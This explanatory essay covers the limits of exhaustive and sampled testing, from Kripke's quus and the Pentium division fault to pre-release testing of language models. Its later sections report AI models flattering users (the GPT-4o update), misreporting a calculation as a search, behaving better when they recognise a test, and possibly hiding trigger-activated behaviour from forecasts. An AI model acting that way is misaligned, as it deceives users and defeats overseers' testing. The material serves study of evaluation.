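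Suppose we can add any of 1,000 kinds of object to a photograph. Each object can enter from one of four sides, at any of 100 points along that side, and reach any of 100 distances into the picture. Adding one object gives 40 million versions of the photograph. Adding five gives more than 10³⁵, before we change the lighting or start on a second photograph.

GPT-2's own predictions can be used to estimate how many texts are plausible. Radford and colleagues tested it on text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to plain letters and spaces, and its largest version scored 0.98 bits per character, almost exactly the rate Shieber assumed. Each character therefore roughly doubles the number of plausible texts, so there are about 10¹²⁰ plausible texts of 400 characters (about 70 words). A text that fills GPT-2's window might have between 2,500 and 5,600 characters, if its tokens are about as long as those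 of the newer models. That gives between 10⁷⁴⁰ and 10¹⁷⁰⁰ plausible texts.

This estimate could be far off. A better model would predict the same text more accurately, and if the true figure were half a bit per character, we would need 800 characters to reach 10¹²⁰. But the estimate also leaves out surprising texts, which people do send, sometimes on purpose. Either way, the realistic part of the table is a tiny fraction of the whole table and is still much too large to build.

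The reply does work if software restricts what people can enter. Suppose a company replaces the text box with a form that has five menus of ten options each. Customers can no longer type what they want, but the model can receive only 100,000 different prompts, and the company can test them all in a tenth of a second at the speed we assumed for GPT-2.

### Waiting for faster computers

Faster hardware helps with tests that are almost feasible. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the time needed to test GPT-2 on every three-token prompt from four years to a day and a half, but testing it on every four-token prompt would still take 200 years.

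To enumerate prompts that are one token longer in the same time, we need a computer that is V times as fast. In general, a computer that is s times as fast gains us

log(s) / log(V) tokens.

For GPT-2, a thousandfold speed-up lengthens the inputs we can test exhaustively by 3 / 4.7 ≈ 0.64 of a token, and a millionfold speed-up by about 1.3 tokens. Gemma 4's larger vocabulary reduces these gains to 0.55 and 1.1 tokens. If computers doubled in speed every two years, each extra token would take 31 years for GPT-2 and 36 years for Gemma 4, until we reached the physical limit at a couple of dozen tokens.

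Developers keep making context windows longer. DeepSeek's V4 models, also from 2026, have a window of a million tokens. In the seven years between GPT-2 and Gemma 4, the window grew by 261,120 tokens. Even if computers had become a thousand times faster in that time, testers could not have enumerated prompts even one token longer than before.

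## Testing everything and testing what seemed important

Testers who can't run a model on every input have to choose which inputs to run. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, part of a guide to software engineering, describes them choosing by risk and priority, which means testing what seems likely to go wrong and what would matter most if it did. This is usually a sensible use of their time, but they can infer how the model handles untested inputs only if certain assumptions hold.

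### How many functions still fit

Suppose a function has N possible inputs and m possible outputs. There are m ways to fill in the first row of its table, m ways to fill in the second, and so on, so there are m^N different functions in total. Once a tester knows the outputs for n of the inputs, only the other N − n rows can still vary:

number of functions that still fit = m^(N − n).

If the tester has tried every input, exactly one function fits the results. If even one input is left, at least as many functions fit as there are possible outputs.

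For XOR, N is 4 and m is 2. A tester who has tried three of the four input pairs, all except 1, 1, still can't tell whether the function is XOR or OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

A function that takes 20 bits and returns yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose a tester has tried a million of them, which is more than 95%. Each of the other 48,576 inputs could have either answer, so 2^48,576 functions still fit the test results, a number with 14,623 digits.

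Of all the yes-or-no functions that match a million test results, exactly half answer yes for any given untested input. If we considered these functions equally likely, we would learn nothing about that input from the results. In practice we expect to learn something from testing, because we think some functions are much more likely than others. For example, we might expect a loan-approval model to treat similar applicants similarly. That expectation comes from what we already believe about the model, and the count of matching functions doesn't support it.

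### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known example of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different operation, *quus*, which gives the same result as plus if both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, they should have answered 5. Even if they had correctly added all 3,249 (57 × 57) pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, their answers would have been the same for plus and quus.

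Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means one rule rather than another. He thought that even a complete account of how the person would answer wouldn't settle this, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Testers have a similar problem. They can find out whether a device computes plus or quus by entering 68 and 57. But if it returns 5, no test of the device can establish whether it is a broken adder or a working "quadder", because that depends on what its designers intended.

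Computers contain operations much like quus. An adder that stores its result in 8 bits can represent numbers only up to 255. If the sum is larger, the adder typically drops the extra bit, which amounts to subtracting 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. A tester who tried all 16,384 pairs of numbers below 128 would see only correct sums.

If we prefer the simplest rule that fits the tests, we will choose plus over quus. This preference is often sensible, but it relies on an assumption about what people build, and it can mislead us. For example, the 8-bit adder that drops the extra bit is a simpler circuit than one that keeps it.

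### What a partial test assumes

Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, uses the term "selection hypotheses" for the assumptions that let testers replace all possible tests with a few. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, write the basic assumption roughly as

if P(t₁) and P(t₂) and … and P(tₙ), then P(x) for every input x,

where t₁ to tₙ are the tested inputs and P(x) means that the program gives the right result for x. The stronger the assumption, the fewer tests are necessary. At one extreme, testers try every input and don't need to assume anything about untested ones. At the other, they assume that the program is correct and run no tests at all. Practical testing falls somewhere in between. Bernot and colleagues complain that testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated, and Gaudel thinks that nobody should present a set of tests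 without them.

Two kinds of hypothesis are especially common. Under a *uniformity hypothesis*, a program that is right for one input in a certain group is right for the whole group. Under a *regularity hypothesis*, a program that is right for every input up to a certain size is right for larger ones too. Both hypotheses fail for the sceptic's quus if the tests use only numbers below 57.

For example, suppose a program has to check whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. A list is in order if its first two numbers are in order and the list without its first number is also in order. This gives four groups:

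| First two in order? | Rest in order? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 1, 2, 3 |
| Yes | No | 1, 3, 2 |
| No | Yes | 4, 2, 6 |
| No | No | 3, 2, 1 |

In an example from Bernot and colleagues, a tester who picks numbers without considering these groups might choose the lists (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6), which both belong in the third row. A faulty program that compared only the first two numbers would pass both tests, but it would also accept (1, 3, 2). With one test from each row, the tester would catch this fault and would need only the weaker assumption that the program is uniform within each row.

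We could split the groups further, for example by how the third number compares with the fourth. Each split weakens the assumption but requires more tests. Gaudel notes that for rules that refer back to themselves, like this one, splitting without end lists every input. So the tester has to decide where to stop.

These groups come from a description of what the program should do, and a faulty program may divide its inputs differently. Bernot and colleagues give the example of a *stack*, a pile of items in which users can add, remove or read only the top one. Their program wrongly returns the height of the pile when a user removes an item, adds another and then reads the top one. The natural way to check a stack's contents is to fill it, read the top item, remove it, read the next one, and so on. A tester who does this never adds an item after removing one, so the bug never appears. The check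 is good enough if the program works like a stack, but that is what the tester was trying to find out. Someone who read the code would see the faulty line.

### When a good choice of tests is enough

Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that, under certain conditions, well-chosen tests can show that a program has no bugs. They thought a theory of testing was overdue. Gaudel (2017), in *How can Formal Specifications benefit to Software Testing?*, quotes their remark that people often test programs and seldom prove them correct, but know more about the theory of proving.

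Their conditions apply to a *criterion*, a rule for deciding which sets of tests are good enough. "Run every line of the program at least once" is a criterion, and many different sets of tests meet it. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain the two conditions:

- The criterion is *reliable* if a program that passes one set of tests meeting it would pass every such set.
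- The criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one set of tests meeting the criterion would reveal it.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing a single set of tests that meets it proves that the program is correct. If the program had an error, it would fail at least one such set, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such set, because the criterion is reliable, but it has already passed one.

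A criterion can easily meet one condition without the other. The criterion "test the input 0 and nothing else" is always reliable, because only one set of tests meets it, but it isn't valid for a program that goes wrong only on other inputs. "Test any one input" is always valid, because some input reveals the error if there is one, but it isn't reliable for a program that is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Zhu and colleagues credit Weyuker and Ostrand's *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980) with the observation that every criterion meets at least one of the conditions for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid for a program, the program has an error that no qualifying set of tests reveals, so the program passes them all and the criterion is reliable.

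Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no general procedure can choose, for every program, a set of tests certain to reveal an error if there is one. With such a procedure, we could run the tests and check the answers to determine whether any given program squares its input, but by Rice's theorem no general method can determine this.

Like Rice's theorem, Howden's result is no obstacle when the number of inputs is finite. But trying every input is then the only black-box method that works for every program, because for any input left out, some possible program fails on that input alone.

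Testers often use criteria based on the program's code, such as running every line or following every path. Goodenough and Gerhart showed with examples that this is usually not enough, and *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) found the same even for very restricted classes of program. Suppose a program should double its input but squares it instead. It has one line and no branches, so a single test runs all of the code and follows its only path. If the input is 0 or 2, the program passes.

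In *mutation testing*, testers plant faults in copies of the program and count how many the tests catch. If a tester replaces doubling with squaring in a correct program, for example, the inputs 0 and 2 don't catch the change, because both operations give the same results for them. But mutation testing also relies on the hypothesis that tests that catch planted faults will catch real ones.

### Assumptions that make a few tests complete

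Doubling and squaring give the same result only for 0 and 2. This follows from a general fact about *polynomials*, which are sums of powers of x multiplied by constants, such as x² or 3x² + 5. The highest power is the polynomial's *degree*. If a tester knows that a program computes a polynomial of degree at most d, the results for d + 1 different inputs are enough to determine its result for every number.

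The difference between two polynomials of degree at most d is also a polynomial of degree at most d, so it can be zero for at most d inputs unless it is zero everywhere. Two such polynomials that agree on d + 1 inputs must therefore be the same. For example, if a program computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 and returns 0, 2 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, it must double every input, so three tests are enough to determine its output for infinitely many inputs.

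This fails if the assumption about the degree is false. Adding x(x − 1)(x − 2) to the rule "double x" changes none of the three results, because the extra term is zero for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. But for the input 3, the new rule gives 12 instead of 6.

*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves a similar result for any known, finite set of candidate programs. If two programs both belong to the set, finitely many tests can establish that they are equivalent, and the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size. For example, if every test ruled out half of the candidates, ten tests would be enough to pick out one program from 1,000. But the set of all yes-or-no functions of 20 bits has 2^1,048,576 members, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 1,048,576, the number of rows in the complete table. So testers save work only if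 they can exclude most functions in advance.

An upper limit on the number of a device's internal states can have the same effect. Moore's theorem, that no finite experiment can identify a machine with an unknown number of states, doesn't apply if we know the limit. Suppose the box with one button and one lamp, where each press should switch the lamp on or off in turn, has at most 1,000 internal states. If it behaves correctly for 1,001 presses in a row, it will do so forever. It must have been in the same state before two of those presses, so from then on it can only repeat what it did between them, which the tester has already seen was correct.

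Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, developed a method for devices with more than one kind of input. The tester first estimates the largest number of states the correct design could have. The tests then follow every transition of the proposed design, and after each one they add further inputs that show which state it led to. If all the responses are correct, the design is correct for every sequence of inputs, however long. Chow tried this with pencil and paper on three designs:

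| Design | States | Kinds of input | Test sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a process control system | 5 | 4 | 48 |
| Part of a telephone system, simplified | 11 | 5 | 135 |
| Graphics command language | 7 | 18 | about 400 |

The sequences averaged only three or four inputs. In the process control system, they revealed a subtle error that tests covering every transition could have missed.

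The guarantee depends on the estimate of the number of states, which Chow says testers must make using human judgement. In all three cases he assumed that the correct design had the same number of states as the proposed one. Allowing for extra states quickly increases the number of tests, because the tester must also try every sequence of inputs that could lead through them. If the telephone design might be missing ten states, the 135 sequences grow to more than a billion (135 × 5¹⁰). A device with just one kilobyte of memory can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so knowing the size of its memory doesn't help a tester much.

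### The Pentium division fault

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993, and the next year customers learned that it sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip worked out the answer one digit at a time, as people do in long division, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The negative digits let it correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too high, as when we write 29 in base 10 as 3 tens followed by −1. Each digit could therefore be approximate, so the chip could look it up in a table with 2,048 cells, using the first few bits of the divisor and the remainder.

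Five cells in the table that should have contained 2 contained 0. When a division reached one of them, the remainder became too large for later digits to correct. Ken Shirriff, who worked out the table's contents by examining the chip under a microscope, reports in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that 16 cells were wrong in total, but 11 had no effect.

Five of the 2,048 cells were bad, but the chip reached them only after an unlikely series of intermediate results, so about 1 in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. Most errors were in the ninth or tenth digit. The largest, such as the one for 4,195,835 / 3,145,727, were about 1 part in 16,000.

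Intel's testers noticed the fault in May 1994, after the chip was on sale. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found it independently while working with prime numbers. Three Pentium computers gave a wrong result for 1/824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered them to everyone, which cost $475 million.

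According to *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995), the errors depended only on the *significands* of the two numbers, which are their digits without the scale. There are 2⁴⁶ pairs of single-precision significands (about 70 trillion), and 1,738 of them gave a wrong single-precision result. Pratt's figures imply that a Pentium could do about 2 million divisions a second. At that rate, one chip would have needed about 13 months to try every pair, and 400 chips could have done it in about a day. Testers would also have needed the right answers to compare with, and a reason to think that the scale didn't matter. An exhaustive test of double precision, which has 2¹⁰⁴ pairs, was not feasible.

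People still disagree about why Intel's earlier tests missed the fault. Pratt suggests that a good set of tests should use every part of a system, but that nobody writes a test for a part they believe no input can reach. If the engineers thought no division could reach the five cells, they would have had no reason to look for one that did. Intel blamed a script that left out some entries when it copied the table. Shirriff thinks this is misleading, because the pattern of wrong cells matches a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk an older table and that testers had trusted the engineers' faulty proof. Shirriff rejects this account because the older processor Colwell mentioned, the 486, had no such table.

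Pratt's suggestion fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying error, because engineers who had miscopied a correct table would still have known that the cells mattered. It also shows that exhaustively testing one component isn't always enough. Checking all 2,048 cells takes almost no time, but testers who had calculated the expected contents from the same wrong boundary would have expected the zeros they found in the faulty cells.

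Intel corrected the chip by putting a 2 in every unused cell, not only in the five that mattered, so the engineers no longer needed to know exactly which cells a division could reach.

### Chosen tests and random tests

Choosing inputs at random avoids relying on anyone's beliefs about which parts of a system matter. Pratt thinks random tests are more likely to reach parts that people wrongly believe to be unreachable. A Pentium doing only random double-precision divisions would have made an error about every 75 minutes, but before a chip exists, engineers can test only a much slower simulation of it.

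Suppose 1% of a program's inputs fail, and a tester can afford 100 tests. One option is to choose 100 inputs at random. Another is to divide the inputs into 100 groups of equal size and test one random input from each, which is a form of *partition testing*. The table gives the probability of finding at least one failure:

| Where the failing inputs are | One test per group | 100 random tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
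| Spread evenly over all groups | 63% | 63% |
| All in one group, which always fails | 100% | 63% |

Partition testing helps if the failing inputs are concentrated in a few groups. The ideal group is what Weyuker and Ostrand call a *revealing subdomain*, in which every input fails if any does, so a single test is enough to reveal an error. This is the uniformity hypothesis again, since one success in such a group implies that every input succeeds.

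If the groups differ in size, partition testing can be worse than random testing. Suppose the model never fails on one group, which contains 1% of the inputs, and fails on 10% of the other group, which contains the remaining 99%. One test in each group has a 10% chance of finding a failure, while two random tests have an almost 19% chance, because both will probably come from the large group.

Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor compared partition testing with random testing in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). They concluded that partition testing is more valuable only when testers choose narrow groups of inputs based on the faults they expect, and those inputs have a good chance of making the program fail. Passing partition tests, as testers usually design them, gives little reason for confidence in the program.

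Coe and Tang (1995) proved that a division on the Pentium can go wrong only if six particular bits of the divisor are all ones. Only 1 divisor in 64 has this pattern, so a tester who used only those divisors would find an error about every 70 seconds instead of about every 75 minutes. But Coe and Tang worked this out after others had found the fault, and nobody would have chosen those divisors without already suspecting the table.

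### What a clean run of random tests shows

Random testing also allows us to calculate how much we have learned when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of the inputs it will receive, and we choose n test inputs independently from the same mix. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so

P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

We can then ask which failure rate would make a clean run so unlikely that it would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

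p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate were higher, we would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall (1997) propose a testing method that uses the same two quantities, an estimate of the program's reliability and the risk that a vendor takes in reporting that estimate to a client.

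The rule needs no hypothesis about how the program works. It holds even for a program with bizarre exceptions, like quus, because it limits only how common the exceptions can be. It does assume that future inputs will come from the same mix as the test inputs. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" if it draws inputs the way they will occur in use, and "nonrepresentative" if it uses some other distribution, such as one in which all inputs are equally likely.

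Pratt found that this made an enormous difference to the Pentium's error rate:

| Numbers divided | Divisions per error |
| --- | --- |
| Random single-precision numbers | 40 billion |
| Random double-precision numbers | 9 billion |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from the number 1 | 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth | 400 |

The last row counts only relative errors of at least one in a million. A tester who ran 3 billion random double-precision divisions would have had a 72% chance of seeing no errors. If they saw none, they could have concluded that the rate was below 1 in a billion, which was correct for random numbers. Someone who divided numbers like 4.999999 by numbers like 14.999999 would still have seen errors constantly.

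Intel and IBM disagreed about the fault for much the same reason. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM thought customers could meet one every few days, and suspended sales of Pentium computers. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel and thinks IBM chose numbers that trigger the fault. Nicely seems to have been the only person to notice the fault in real work. In *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, which the Notebook Archive posted in 2018, the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica say that their huge set of routine tests never triggered the fault naturally.

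The rule of three also shows why testing can't establish that a system is extremely reliable. For aircraft controls, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the others could outvote one that failed. This would help a great deal if the versions failed independently, but at such low failure rates nobody can run enough tests to show that they do.

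### Finding a single wrong input

A low failure rate can still leave a large number of failures. GPT-2 has 3.2 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. Suppose a tester chose a billion of them at random and found nothing wrong. The rule of three would limit the failure rate to 3 in a billion, but the model could still fail on almost 10¹⁵ of these prompts.

Suppose the model gets exactly one of N possible inputs wrong, and a tester tries n different inputs at random. This is like shuffling all N inputs and testing the first n. The one the model gets wrong is equally likely to be anywhere in the shuffled list, so the tester finds it with probability n/N. If the inputs are five-token prompts and the tester tries a billion of them, this probability is about 3 in 10¹⁵.

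Testing the yes-or-no function of 20 bits on a million different random inputs would find a single wrong answer with probability 1,000,000 / 1,048,576, or about 95%. With two wrong answers, the chance of missing both is only about 0.2%. So if the function differed from the expected one anywhere, the tester would probably notice, even though 2^48,576 functions would still fit the results.

These probabilities hold only if the tester chooses inputs at random. Someone who can predict which inputs the tester will try can hide a wrong answer among the others, where the tester has no chance of finding it. Random choice prevents this, but the chance of finding the wrong answer is still tiny when n/N is tiny. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that a program can contain deviations that no efficient black-box test will find.

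## How language models are tested

### What the tests cover

AI companies test a new model before they release it and publish many of the results in a *system card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) reports tests on forbidden content, health, false statements and deception of users. It also covers *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get around a model's refusals, and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes assessments of dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes tests on user wellbeing, bias and conversations of several turns.

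A test set typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A hundred sets of 1,000 prompts would total 100,000 prompts, about twice the number of possible one-token prompts for GPT-2.

Testers mostly pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that testers across the industry usually take prompts from software, human writers and real conversations, and select them for being difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, for example, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

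Each kind of test needs its own selection hypothesis before its results can say anything about other inputs:

| Kind of test | What testers have to assume |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts that made earlier models misbehave | The new model fails in the same kinds of situation as the old ones |
| Known jailbreaks | A model that resists known tricks also resists new ones |
| Conversations of several turns | A model that behaves well for that many turns behaves well for more |
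| Dangerous capabilities | If testers can't get the model to do a dangerous task, nobody else can |
| Trial with a few users | Other users send similar messages, and the replies people like are good ones |

The assumption about jailbreaks is probably the weakest, because attackers keep looking for tricks that the testers missed. Prompts that made earlier models misbehave help check whether an old fault has come back, but they may include none of the prompts on which the new model fails.

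### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

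OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated tests, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who had spent time with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the experts' unease and released the update.

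More test inputs would probably not have helped much. Users in the trial were sending real messages and presumably getting sycophantic replies, so the sample already included the relevant rows of the table. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns to evaluate those replies, and people often like flattery. This is the oracle problem again. Scoring every row of the updated model's complete table by user approval would still have produced a good score.

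OpenAI had also begun to use the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. The company believes this helped weaken another training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore partly measured whether training had made the model more popular, and the results showed that it had.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company suspects that the combination caused the problem. Testing changes one at a time also assumes that they don't interact.

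OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and that worries about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

### Trying every token

Hardly anyone choosing test prompts by importance would try "SolidGoldMagikarp". It is a single token in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and several other models use, and it became well known because some models respond to it with nonsense. Tokens like this exist because developers usually build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token, but the model learns almost nothing about that token if the string is rare or absent in the second.

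Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these tokens in the weights. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In many models, training pulls these numbers slightly towards zero, and they move away again only when the token appears in the training text. Numbers close to zero therefore suggest that the token rarely appeared in training. Some models use the same list for reading and writing a token, and for those the researchers compared each list with the lists of tokens they knew to be unused. A computer can check a whole vocabulary this way without running the model.

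The researchers then ran the model on the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They put each token into repetitive prompts that would make any normal token very likely to come next. If the model still gave the token a probability below 1%, they counted it as confirmed.

For one model, OLMo v1.7, they ran the same check on every token that they could put in a prompt:

| Tokens tried on OLMo v1.7 | Number tried | Number confirmed |
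| --- | --- | --- |
| The most suspicious 2% | 993 | 175 |
| All testable tokens | 49,575 | 191 |

The exhaustive check found 16 tokens that the selection missed, but it took 50 times as many tests. The selection still did very well because the researchers used the weights to guide it. If they had picked 993 tokens at random, they could have expected to find about four.

In most of the models the researchers studied, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was faulty in this way. They traced some of the faulty tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to their origin. Several came from a single document that repeated a long string of run-together Latin filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

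Google's Gemma team fixed a fault in its tokenizer after Land and Bartolo reported it, and the maintainers of a program that extracts text from Wikipedia accepted another fix. But new vocabularies have new faults. Land and Bartolo also found problem tokens in GPT-4o, which has a different vocabulary from OpenAI's earlier models. Some of these tokens seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

Even the check on all 49,575 tokens covered only one unusual token at a time, in a few fixed prompts, so it could have missed pairs of tokens that cause problems only when they appear together.

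### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from those its users will send, and the model handles all of them correctly. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 prompts in 10,000. If users send a billion prompts a day, it could still fail nearly 300,000 times a day.

A billion is a realistic number of queries, since Jones and colleagues estimate that widely used models receive billions a day. As with aircraft controls, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic at a billion queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that are almost impossible to observe in testing.

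### Forecasting the worst query

Software picks each token partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request might comply on the hundredth attempt, or on the billionth. An ordinary test that records one reply per prompt can't distinguish these cases, because both look like a refusal. To measure the difference, Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. They use these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries than they have tested.

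For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. In most of their experiments, they picked a particular harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the next-token probabilities, instead of waiting for a harmful reply to appear. We calculated the chance of "probably edible" for the mushroom in the same way.

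They found a regular pattern in the highest probabilities. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Then −log q(n) is roughly a power of n, which means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about the same factor. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the factor is one half:

| One query in | reaches an elicitation probability of | −log₁₀ of that probability |
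| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

A tester with 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows. An ordinary test would almost certainly produce only refusals at those probabilities, but the tester could halve the last column twice more to forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would get a harmful reply about one time in ten. The actual method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores.

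The method relies on an assumption about the *tail*, the rare queries with the highest probabilities. According to *extreme value theory*, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions, and Jones and colleagues assume the pattern is the Gumbel distribution. They fit the line to queries they have seen, so it can't account for a different kind of query further out in the tail. If a model complied with any request containing a secret phrase, and none of the 1,000 test queries came close to that phrase, the forecast would not change.

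When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That was one of the better settings, and across all their misuse experiments on the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in those experiments was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a company to release a model that it should have held back.

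Risk can also build up over many queries, even when no single query is especially likely to get a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99%.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking them meant generating all the extra queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it that far.

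They also assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers. That mix can affect the results. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts as well as between models. The Pentium's error rate also depended on which numbers people divided.

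An alternative is to search for bad prompts with software that keeps adjusting a prompt until the model misbehaves. This can find prompts that random sampling would never hit. But it can also miss failures, and the ones it finds may be too rare to ever come up in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't tell us how probable it is.

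### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had started using a more direct way to get the right mix of prompts. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations between an existing model and users who let the company use their data, removes the last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. Testers then count how often the new replies contain misbehavior. In the previous section's terms, this is representative random testing, and the selection hypothesis is that next month's conversations will resemble last month's.

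The company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues, who did the research, also examined 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about as many as random guessing would.

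For GPT-5.4, however, replaying conversations gave a better estimate than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. Replaying did better where there was a real change to detect. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error more to differences between the simulated and real tools than to any change in what users asked.

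OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day.

### When a model can recognize a test

Many test prompts are easy to recognize as tests, and models may behave better when they recognize one. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If a model responds differently to prompts that look like tests, even a large random sample of test prompts won't reliably show how it responds to users.

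OpenAI measured this by asking GPT-5.2 to say whether conversations came from real use or from a test:

| Source of the conversation | Share that GPT-5.2 labelled as a test |
| --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests, such as the SWE-Bench coding tasks | almost 100% |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it labels as real and in none of those it labels as tests. Testers would see almost no misbehaviour in 10,000 traditional prompts, but about 190 cases in 10,000 replayed conversations.

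The last row of OpenAI's results covers tests of mostly artificial examples. OpenAI says many of its own tests use real conversations and don't have this problem. A model that can correctly identify a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently during a test.

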